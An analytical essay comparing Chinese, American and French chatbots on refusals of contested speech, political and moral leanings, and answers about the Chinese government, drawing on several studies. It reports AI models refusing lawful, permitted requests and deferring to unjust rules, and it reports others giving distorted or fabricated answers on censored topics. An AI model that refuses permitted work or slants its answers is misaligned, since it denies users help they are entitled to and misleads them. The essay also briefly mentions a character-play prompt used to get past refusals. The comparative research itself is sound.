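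Alibaba's low rank is odd because its two recent Qwen 3.5 models scored near 80%. Its index was below Anthropic's 42.9 under the old judge and above Anthropic's 39.3 under the new one. Changing the judge moved Alibaba's index by no more than a point, so it must lie between about 39 and 44. Other Alibaba models from the same months must have scored far lower than the Qwen 3.5 models, so "near 80" is a poor summary of the company.

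Mistral's models also vary more than their reputation suggests. SpeechMap's developer says they have been minimally censored since the earliest releases, but under the new judge an early Mistral 7B model scored 70.7% and Mistral Small from January 2025 scored 70.4%. Small models sometimes fail because they write badly, so poor writing rather than refusal may explain part of the gap between these two models and Large 3.

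xAI's models usually scored above 90%, but Grok 4 Fast scored 77.5% with reasoning and 77.9% without. After SpeechMap published the result, someone at xAI asked for a new test because the company had rewritten the model's system prompt to reduce refusals. On the second test, the model scored 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without. A few lines of instructions raised the score by 17 to 20 points, about the difference between the scores of Qwen 3.5 Plus and Mistral Large 3.

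Some of the refusals that users met in Grok 4 Fast depended on text that xAI could change at will, which complicates any reading of refusals as values that a model absorbed in training. xAI also responded to bad publicity by making the assistant refuse less. This complicates the commercial explanation, because concern for reputation can reduce caution as well as increase it.

xAI didn't keep this consistent. Its later Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with reasoning and 62.6% without, and that second figure cost the company first place. SpeechMap's developer suggests that xAI may have tuned the model's behaviour only in reasoning mode. Whatever the cause, the two modes of one American model are further apart than Qwen 3.5 Plus and Mistral Large 3.

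### The gap between countries and the spread between labs

A few of these scores are enough to compare the effect of country with the effect of lab. Three American models, Grok 4 (98.0), Google's Gemma 3 27B (74.6) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (29.0), have an average score of 67.2 and a standard deviation of about 35. Qwen 3.5 Plus scores 80.4, 13 points above that average, so the Chinese model looks more permissive than the American models on average.

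Suppose Chinese labs vary as much as American ones. The standard error of a difference between three labs and one is then

35 × √(1/3 + 1) ≈ 40 points.

The choice of labs could easily produce a 13-point gap by chance, and also Mistral Large 3's 31-point lead over the American average. The choice of model matters as much. If Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 49.8, replaced Qwen 3.5 Plus, the Chinese score would be 17 points below the American average instead of 13 above it.

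Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) made a fairer comparison for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, by giving one set of requests to many companies' models at the same time. In August and September 2025 they sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts in English to eight models, including three from outside the United States (Mistral Medium 3.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B). In 24 prompts the user asked what arguments people give for a position, and in the other 40 the user asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The positions often came in opposing pairs, such as that Russia is responsible for the war between Russia and Ukraine, and that Ukraine is responsible for it.

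The table gives the share of prompts that each model accepted.

| Model | Country | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | United States | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 100% | 58% | 73% |
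| Mistral Medium 3.1 | France | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 75% | 40% | 53% |

The five American models average 88% and the two Chinese ones 66.5%, a gap of about 21 points, but the American models alone span 27 points. Of the 21 possible pairs among these seven models, three average 66.5% or less, so a pair picked at random would average at least this low about one time in seven. Even if the two Chinese models had ranked last and second last, the probability would have been one in 21. A comparison with only two Chinese labs can therefore hardly give a decisive result, and there is only one French model to compare.

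Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each model each prompt only once, which adds some noise to these percentages. The percentages also depend on how the team defined refusal. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it fulfilled the request and added counterarguments. Counting only open refusals would miss some evasions. The Future of Free Speech reported that in a separate test by its partners at Princeton, some models asked to write posts against a viewpoint wrote in its favour 22% of the time.

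Claude Sonnet 4 accepted every request to set out arguments but only 23 of the 40 requests for a post, so its refusals seem to have been more about writing one-sided advocacy than about the subjects themselves. GPT-5 and Gemini showed a milder form of the same pattern, and Grok did not show it.

The policies also change quickly. In a smaller exercise in February 2024, the think tank found that Anthropic's model accepted 36% of prompts, Google's 46% and OpenAI's 71%. The 2025 figures were 73%, 91% and 80%. The researchers had added prompts by then, so the comparison is inexact, but acceptance roughly doubled at Anthropic and Google in about eighteen months. As with medical disclaimers, it is hard to find a similarly large and fast change in American opinion.

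The same publication ranks the eight companies on "free-speech culture", and Mistral comes sixth with 46% of the available points. That ranking also covers published policies, openness and transparency, so it doesn't contradict Mistral's 95% on the prompts.

### Requests about governments

The Chinese models' low scores reflect two kinds of refusal. Of the eight models, only DeepSeek and Qwen declined any of the 24 requests for arguments. DeepSeek declined five and Qwen six, all on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Taiwan, the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs or Xi Jinping's consolidation of power. These refusals account for the whole difference between countries on this half of the test.

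DeepSeek accepted 80% of the requests for Facebook posts, more than GPT-5 or Claude, so these results don't show a general caution about advocacy among Chinese models. Qwen declined 24 of the 40 requests, but the published percentages don't separate posts about China from the rest, so it may have been cautious about both.

The same mixture affects SpeechMap's totals. Suppose a tenth of its requests were for criticism of the Chinese government and Qwen 3.5 Plus declined them all. The model's overall score of 80.4% would then mean a score of about 89% (80.4 ÷ 0.9) on the other requests. The two kinds of refusal can also rise together. According to dev.ua, SpeechMap's developer found that the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 was less permissive than its predecessor on contentious speech generally and was the most censored DeepSeek model on criticism of the Chinese government.

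The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that even requests about governments separate Chinese models from American ones. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models, all American except DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of these actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

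The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off. They repeated each request five times. A short system prompt told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, so the models might refuse more often without it.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Among the American models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%, Gemini 3 Pro 1% and 30%, and Llama 4 Maverick 0% and 30%. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both groups, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. DeepSeek-R1 refused 4% and 30%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 7% and 35%, which puts the Chinese models well within the American range.

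DeepSeek's models also refused requests about restrictive countries other than China. About a fifth of the requests about the five restrictive countries concerned China, so if DeepSeek-R1 had refused all of those and no others, its refusal rate would have been about 20%. Its actual rate was 30%, which means it refused at least an eighth of the requests about Cambodia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the minimum is nearly a fifth. Both minimums are higher than the models' refusal rates for permissive countries, so a rule protecting the Chinese government can't fully explain the refusals.

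American models also refused to write against rulers who had no authority over their makers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi, and did the same for the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes explained that it wouldn't write such material about any political leader, but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the user was in Australia. The Board warns that a model's explanation is unreliable evidence of why it refused.

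Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's leaders and institutions, against 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. The study's Taiwan figures for several other models conflict with its overall rates, so Claude's are the safest to use. They show an American model treating Taiwan as a delicate subject even when the user wants to criticise Taipei rather than Beijing.

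The difference between the two groups of jurisdictions is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between chatbots, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The interval is wide largely because the study covered just ten jurisdictions, even though it collected 13,524 answers.

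Neither of the two main explanations predicts this pattern well. American political opinion would be an odd reason for a model to shield the Saudi crown prince from satire, and an American company seems to risk more at home by criticising Trump than by criticising the king of Cambodia. A habit of respecting rules may explain the pattern better. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help users get around rules, even rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. A model with that habit could treat a law against insulting a king as another rule to follow. Models may also have learned from news reports that protest is dangerous in some countries. The Board did not test these possibilities, and Suzor, one of its members, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that they don't know exactly why the models behave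 this way.

### Graver requests

A defender of the commercial explanation can answer that labs share caution about requests that would be disastrous for any seller to fulfill, such as help with a killing. On this view, contested speech is a poor test of shared caution, because few customers will abandon a company whose assistant wrote a speech about felons' voting rights.

The Oversight Board's study offers some support. The Board also asked the ten models to argue that violence against a given leader or institution was justified, or to write a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The models refused 94% of these requests for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. The two DeepSeek models refused over 97%, as did both Claude models and both GPT models. Replies that violence can't be justified counted as refusals, so these rates include answers that engaged with the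 question.

The models did not fully agree even here. Gemini 3 Flash refused 72% of the requests and Grok 4 Fast refused 73%. When the user asked for a justification of violence, Gemini 3 Flash gave one in 46% of its answers, appealing to a right of revolution or to just war theory. Both exceptions are American models, so the disagreement is again between labs in one country. Google's own models also differed, since Gemini 3 Pro refused 96%.

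*Responsible AI Bench*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, covers a wider range of harmful text. It gives each model 50 adversarial prompts in four local settings, about topics such as hate speech, self-harm, violence and misconduct. The average refusal rate is 88%, which suggests that refusing harmful requests is common across the field. But an average over many labs doesn't show whether Chinese, French and American models refuse equally often.

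Both evaluations mostly test offensive or violent writing. Neither tests requests for practical instructions on making a weapon, where a company would have most to lose, and the Board's study doesn't include Mistral. The reply is plausible for the most serious requests, and the figures for DeepSeek fit it, but those figures are a narrow basis for a claim about all commercial assistants.

If commercial caution covers only requests that could end in serious harm, it no longer explains why Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined most of SpeechMap's lawful requests while Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4 accepted nearly all of them. The models' agreement on violence also doesn't favour the commercial explanation over the one based on American opinion. Most people in China, France and the United States disapprove of political killing, so models that had absorbed their makers' views would also refuse to endorse it.

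## Moral values and party politics

Chinese and American people disagree about some moral questions, such as whether homosexuality can be justified. If models take their opinions from the people who build them, Chinese models' answers to these questions should be closer to Chinese people's than American models' answers are. Haslett and colleagues tested ten models from each country and did not find this difference.

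### Twenty models and two questionnaires

The American models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Chinese ones included DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and Ernie 4.5. Each model filled in two questionnaires. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements covering six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Respondents rate actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

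The human answers came from earlier surveys. The moral foundations data covered 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents, and the World Values Survey data covered 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans. Each model answered every question 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, and the researchers used its average answer in each language.

They then normalised the ratings by subtracting each respondent's mean and dividing by that respondent's standard deviation. Someone who rates three actions 9, 5 and 1 and someone who rates them 6, 5 and 4 both get 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The similarity of two respondents is again a cosine, which is 1 for this pair. A third person who ranked the actions in the opposite order with the same spacing would score −1 against both. The measure therefore compares how people rank the actions and ignores how extreme their ratings are.

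All twenty models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones (about 0.285 versus 0.315). On the moral foundations, the gap was about 0.175, with no sign that it depended on a model's country of origin.

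The 0.30 figure covers fifteen models because the other five refused at least one survey question, such as the one on abortion, all 20 times it was asked. Three of the five were American (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two were Chinese (Ernie 4.5 and an older DeepSeek model), so the refusals don't divide by country either. Three of the five answered once the system prompt gave them a nationality.

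Prompting in Chinese made a small difference. On the World Values Survey, a model's answers were 0.042 more similar to a person's when the questionnaire was in that person's language, 0.038 more similar when the prompt told the model that it shared the person's nationality, and 0.008 more similar when the model came from the person's country. Switching from English to Chinese brings a model closer to Chinese people and takes it further from Americans, which narrows the gap by about 0.08. Language thus mattered about five times as much as the company's nationality, but its effect was far too small to reverse the result. Language also had a strong effect in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, where Han and Liu put 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models and the answers clustered more by language than by model.

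One of Haslett and colleagues' checks weakens the evidence from the moral foundations. They compared the average Chinese ratings with individual people's ratings and found that the average was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This could happen if the Chinese respondents disagreed more among themselves, because any single list of ratings would then match them less well. But that can't fully explain why the models' ratings were closer to Americans', since the difference was larger for all twenty models than for the Chinese average. On the World Values Survey, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, as one would expect, so that survey gives the better evidence.

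### The questions behind the resemblance

To find out which questions made the models look American, the researchers repeated the calculation, leaving out one moral concern or survey question each time. Without the care statements, the American lead on the moral foundations shrank by 0.056, about a third. Americans and models gave those statements their highest ratings, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ones. Leaving out authority or loyalty made the lead larger, so the answers on those concerns had brought the models closer to Chinese respondents.

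On the World Values Survey, the question about homosexuality contributed most (0.028 of a gap of 0.278), followed by corporal punishment (0.025), casual sex (0.019) and taking government benefits without being entitled to them (0.018). Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and the other two more justifiable. The models' answers leaned toward the American position on all four. Abortion and divorce contributed less, in the same direction. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, which would be strange if they had learned the view from people in China.

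No single question accounts for much more than a tenth of the gap, so the resemblance is unlikely to come from special training on one or two sensitive subjects. The official requirement that Chinese models embody socialist values also seems to have had little effect on these answers, though it may affect answers about the Chinese state.

Haslett and colleagues suggest three causes: English-language text, training for harmlessness, and distillation from American models. Harmlessness fits the result on care well, but they doubt that it explains the World Values Survey answers. Disagreement about corporal punishment is partly about whether it does unacceptable harm, so a developer who trains a model to be harmless has to take a side. The researchers think Chinese companies more likely picked up these values from standard data and methods than chose them.

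Their design can't separate these causes, because it compares finished models, any of which may have undergone all three. It also compares the models with only two populations, Americans and Chinese people. A model with the opinions of a typical Swede would have to match one of them more closely, and it might well be the Americans. Haslett and colleagues cite two studies that compared GPT models with respondents from dozens of countries and found that the models resembled people in Western countries, or in countries culturally close to the United States. Those studies did not include Chinese models.

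### Sixty-six models in one parliament

Moral questionnaires are only indirect evidence about party politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) placed Chinese and Western models among real politicians. Before the 2023 Swiss election, candidates had answered policy questions on Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler gave the same questions, in German, to 66 models from five countries and compared their answers to 67 of the questions with those of 184 members of the National Council. In a statistical analysis, the main dimension on which the members differed matched the usual order of the parties from left to right.

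All 66 models fell in one small area to the left of the parliament's centre. Their agreement was highest with the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The models varied less along the left–right line than the members of four of the six parties did. Country of origin didn't predict a model's position (p = 0.872). If origin had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 87% of the time. Barmettler acknowledges that the test could have missed a small effect, but nothing suggests that Chinese and American models form separate groups.

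Barmettler then had nine leading models vote on 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026, using the official summaries of the proposals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of them in German, which left eight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. On the questionnaire, the models' agreement with parties had fallen steadily from left to right, with an average correlation of −0.77. On the referenda the correlation was +0.34, and most models were closest to the Centre party. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

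Barmettler favours the explanation that the questionnaire asks about principles, while a referendum concerns a specific bill with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more bills will seem to move right even if its politics haven't changed. Grok 4.20 fits this explanation. It rejected 45 of the 48 proposals, both progressive and conservative, and Mistral's model behaved similarly. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a tendency to reject change doesn't explain why they moved to the centre.

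The models may have remembered the vote results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals, and most of those votes had probably been in the news before its training ended. Barmettler argues that memory can't explain the shift, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if the centre parties were on the winning side more often than the others, a model that merely recalled the results would look centrist. Two models did match the majority almost as often on votes held after their release, which is some evidence against recall, but there were only eight such votes for each.

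The referenda thus cast doubt on how deep the left-wing lean goes, but not on the similarity between chatbots from different countries. Studies of other European countries also find a shared lean. In the German voting-advice test in *Large Means Left* (2025), DeepSeek R1 had the median score, and larger models were further left than small ones. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that the large versions of both Qwen and Llama attached more negative sentiment to the names of far-right politicians than to those of other politicians.

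### American party questions

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, asked 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East about American party politics, including immigration, abortion and the presidential election. Their score multiplies a model's direction by its consistency:

score = (D − R) / N × (1 − H / log₂ 3)

Here D and R are the numbers of Democratic and Republican answers, N is the total including neutral ones, and H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread over the three kinds. A model that gives the Democratic answer 80% of the time and the Republican answer 20% of the time has a direction of 0.6, but its inconsistency reduces the score to about 0.33.

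The average score was 0.23, on the Democratic side, and region had no significant effect on whether a model was left-leaning, centre-left or centre-right. The American model Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM 2.5 both scored 1.00, the maximum. Two of Google's Gemma models and the Chinese GLM-4 had the three most Republican scores, between −0.33 and −0.39. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered only about two-thirds of the time. When a model refused, the researchers tried again with a prompt telling it to play a character free of its usual norms, so some of the scores don't measure default behaviour.

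In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six newer models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, again falls within the range of the American models.

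Those percentages depend on the format. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* objects that the newspaper's 30-word limit on answers left little room for a second side, and reports that ChatGPT usually gave both sides under more realistic conditions. But Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the limit doesn't fully explain why the other models were one-sided. A company that wanted its assistant to stay out of party disputes would want it to answer as Gemini did, and most of the other models presented both sides much less often.

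Human judges gave another ranking in research summarised by Stanford's business school. Americans rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and xAI's second, and saw Google's and DeepSeek's as indistinguishable from neutral. The newspaper's measure, by contrast, placed DeepSeek nearly as far left as OpenAI. The model versions may differ, but the disagreement makes it risky to rank labs by a single test.

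### American and Chinese issues in two languages

A country-of-origin effect does appear when the questions concern the countries themselves. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, collected 30 issues about the United States from Chinese news and 30 about China from American news. They framed each issue in three ways and inserted it into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the outline of a report, in two languages, which made 36,000 prompts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the resulting texts as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the issue, after Lim and Röttger had checked several candidate judges against human coders.

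The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, calculated from Lim and Röttger's results.

| Model | Country | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | +12 | +19 | −22 | +13 |
| Llama 3.3 | United States | +3 | +8 | −28 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −6 | −14 | −18 | +23 |
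| Qwen 3 | China | −6 | −16 | −14 | +28 |

In every column, both Chinese models are more favourable to China or more critical of the United States than both American models. With two models per country, chance would produce that order in any one column one time in six, and the columns aren't independent, because the same four models appear in each. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if origin mattered. Language also mattered. The Chinese models were more often unfavourable than favourable on Chinese issues when they wrote in English, and more often favourable when they wrote in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini showed the same reversal.

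Lim and Röttger compared the influence of language and country of origin using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same mix of stances and grows as the mixes differ. The average divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between countries of origin. Language mattered more for many issues about China, while origin mattered more for most issues about the United States.

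Few of these issues divide American parties. Gun violence does, but most of the list concerns foreign policy, trade and how each government behaves. Models can agree on taxes or abortion and still disagree about American influence in Latin America, so the study is consistent with Barmettler's and Peng's results.

Models don't always favor their makers' home countries. In one test in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen 3 all treated China less favorably, and the United States more favorably, than an unbiased reference would.

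### How models can lean alike and still reflect their makers

The best-known evidence that origin matters comes from Buyl and colleagues, whose study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in January 2026. Because models' answers to direct questions about their opinions change with the wording, they instead asked each of 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. For example, Claude rated its own description of Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence files, as neutral. To find patterns, they labelled each person with the causes the person supported or opposed, using 61 tags such as equality or nationalisation.

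Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were particularly critical of opponents of the Chinese state, and models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Models from the same country also differed. Among American models questioned in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models questioned in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups more than the others did, and Baidu's favoured those associated with central planning.

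These findings describe relative differences between regions, which largely reconciles them with the findings of a common lean. Before comparing regions, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each tag and then the average for each region. In an invented example, Western models rate environmentalists at 0.80 and nationalists at 0.50, and Chinese models rate them at 0.74 and 0.54. Both groups prefer the environmentalists. Subtracting the tag averages, 0.77 and 0.52, leaves the Western models at +0.03 and −0.02 and the Chinese models at −0.03 and +0.02. Subtracting the regional averages then leaves the Western models at +0.025 for environmentalists and −0.025 for nationalists, with the signs reversed for the Chinese models. The shared preference disappears from the results because the study compares models only with one another.

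Haslett and colleagues compared models with people, so their results show any lean that all the models share. In terms of the first section's model of country and lab effects, they mainly measured the overall mean, whereas Buyl and colleagues removed that mean and measured the remaining differences. The overall mean can be large while the differences around it are small but real. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, told PsyPost that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

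Buyl and colleagues found Grok at the conservative end of the American models they compared. In the Washington Post's test, a later version gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. On transgender rights it took only a right-leaning position, which matches the public position of its owner, Elon Musk. Grok may therefore partly reflect Musk's views while sharing most of the left lean of other models.

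The two sets of studies also cover different subjects. Compared with American models questioned in English, Chinese models questioned in Chinese gave much lower ratings mostly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and much higher ratings mostly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Few of these people have much to do with debates over abortion or tax rates.

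Language probably accounts for some of the regional difference. Buyl and colleagues questioned each model only in languages it supports, and most of the Chinese models supported only Chinese and English. By their list of languages, Chinese accounts for 4 of the 12 model-language combinations from Chinese labs, but only 5 of the 42 from American, French and German labs. All models gave somewhat different answers in Chinese, so averaging over these combinations makes the labs look further apart than if every model had answered in the same languages.

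### American, partisan or educated opinion

"American opinion" could mean the values of Americans in general, the positions of one American party, or a liberal outlook common among educated people in many countries. Haslett and colleagues treat all American respondents as one group, so their comparison can't separate these possibilities. On homosexuality and corporal punishment, the models might be closer to an American Democrat, a typical American and a Dutch graduate than to the average Chinese respondent.

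GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty in the Washington Post's test. Chinese respondents in the World Values Survey rated it as highly justifiable, and the Decoder notes that a majority of Americans have supported it for decades, so DeepSeek's model agreed with neither the Chinese nor the American majority. *IssueBench* (2025) found that models' writing was closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters on 17 of 20 issues. On party politics, then, the models' views don't match those of Americans in general.

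It is much harder to say whether they are the views of Democrats in particular. The lean also appears in Swiss and German tests. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which models voted on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The study found left-leaning or centrist positions and a bias against right-wing conservative parties. These results rule out simple loyalty to an American party but not American influence, because a model that had learned Democrats' views on climate, welfare and immigration would also fall on the left in most European parliaments.

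Many individual answers are just as ambiguous. GPT-5.5 supported single-payer health care, in which the government pays for everyone's treatment. In the United States the left holds this position, but the main conservative parties in Britain and Canada accept publicly funded health care. The answer could reflect the views of American progressives or ordinary opinion in several other countries.

Questions on which American liberals and liberals elsewhere disagree would be more informative. France's ban on headscarves and other conspicuous religious symbols in state schools became law in 2004 with the votes of most Socialist members of parliament, while many American liberals would consider it religious discrimination. If French, Chinese and American models all opposed the ban, even when asked in French, that would suggest a specifically American influence. If they all supported it, or if only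 the French models did, an American source would be less likely. One question wouldn't be enough, but a few dozen, along with answers from people of different parties and levels of education in each country, would separate explanations that the existing surveys can't distinguish.

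## Answers about Chinese politics

Chinese and American chatbots that give similar answers on abortion or taxation differ sharply on the Chinese government. This is the clearest difference in how assistants from different countries behave. It is usually larger than the differences among American labs, unlike the gaps in disclaimers or in contested speech. The size of the difference depends heavily on the language of the question and on how researchers treat refusals.

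### Pan and Xu's questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The questions covered sensitive subjects, drawn from events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The researchers asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations and detected refusals by searching short answers for stock phrases.

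When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8%. If country made no difference, all four Chinese models would refuse more often than all five American ones by chance once in 126 times. But the American models came from only two companies, and if we compare the six companies instead of the nine models, the chance is one in 15.

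The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals. The results for accuracy are less clear. An answer counted as "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key facts. For a question about Gao Yu, for example, these were that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American range of 6% to 10%.

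BaiChuan's low figure may be misleading. It refused far more than 8% of the questions, so refusals can't have counted as inaccurate. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, then about one in five of the answers it gave, which covered 40% of the questions, was completely inaccurate. On the same assumption, the figure for DeepSeek is about one in three.

Some of these errors may be unrelated to censorship. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat such fabrications as a sign of censorship because the false answer hides the true one, but models of that period also produced false biographies of people no government wanted to censor.

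Comparing questions within the set gives better evidence that the subject affects how the models respond. Pan and Xu classed 30 of the questions as less sensitive, because the Chinese government allows discussion of the topic or publicises its own account. They checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each one. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often, and the gap between them and the American models shrank. A general lack of ability, or a general caution about politics, would have produced a similar gap on the more sensitive and less sensitive questions.

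Models from both countries refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two countries' models.

Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, date from 2025. The percentages therefore apply to an early generation of Chinese chatbots.

### Current models

In an October 2026 study for Vals AI, Ozerov asked 25 newer models hundreds of questions about China. The study counts a response as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government in a way that looks positive from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of values. Someone who believed any state should be free to ban dangerous rumours could therefore score as pro-China without knowing any of Beijing's positions.

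A score of zero on his scale means that an answer was mixed, not that it was unbiased. On a question such as whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, the accurate answer is critical of the government, so an accurate model should score below zero. The scale is better for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

Ozerov's chart appears to list the models from most to least pro-China. DeepSeek's older R1 comes first, followed by Qwen3.8 Max, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Grok 4.7 comes last, just below three OpenAI models. Ten Chinese and eleven American models make 110 pairs, and the Chinese model ranks higher in 106 of them. Three of the four exceptions involve Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, which ranks below Google's Gemini 4 Argon and two other American models. The Chinese models come from nine labs, so this result is much harder to attribute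 to the habits of one or two companies than the result on contested speech was.

Of the four models from other countries, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 ranks seventh, in the middle of the Chinese models. The other three rank among the American models, with France's Mistral Large 4 at 15th, Canada's Command A Plus at 17th and Germany's Kolibri-1 at 20th. Solar's position may reflect only the company that made it.

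Ozerov also found that the lean no longer appears mainly as refusals. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely do, and often endorse official positions instead. A researcher who repeated Pan and Xu's count of refusals today could wrongly conclude that most Chinese labs had stopped censoring their models.

There were exceptions, with Chinese models sometimes severely criticising the Chinese government and models from elsewhere occasionally repeating its narratives. In some routine tasks where nobody had asked about politics, models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

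### Language, location and task

Most of the models Ozerov tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. He also found slightly more favourable answers in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

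Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question to guess where the user is and what answer is wanted there. He tested this with system prompts naming the country of the company using the model, and naming the United States generally reduced the lean. This supports his suggestion, though it doesn't rule out another cause of the language effect, namely that text in Chinese is on average more favourable to the Chinese government.

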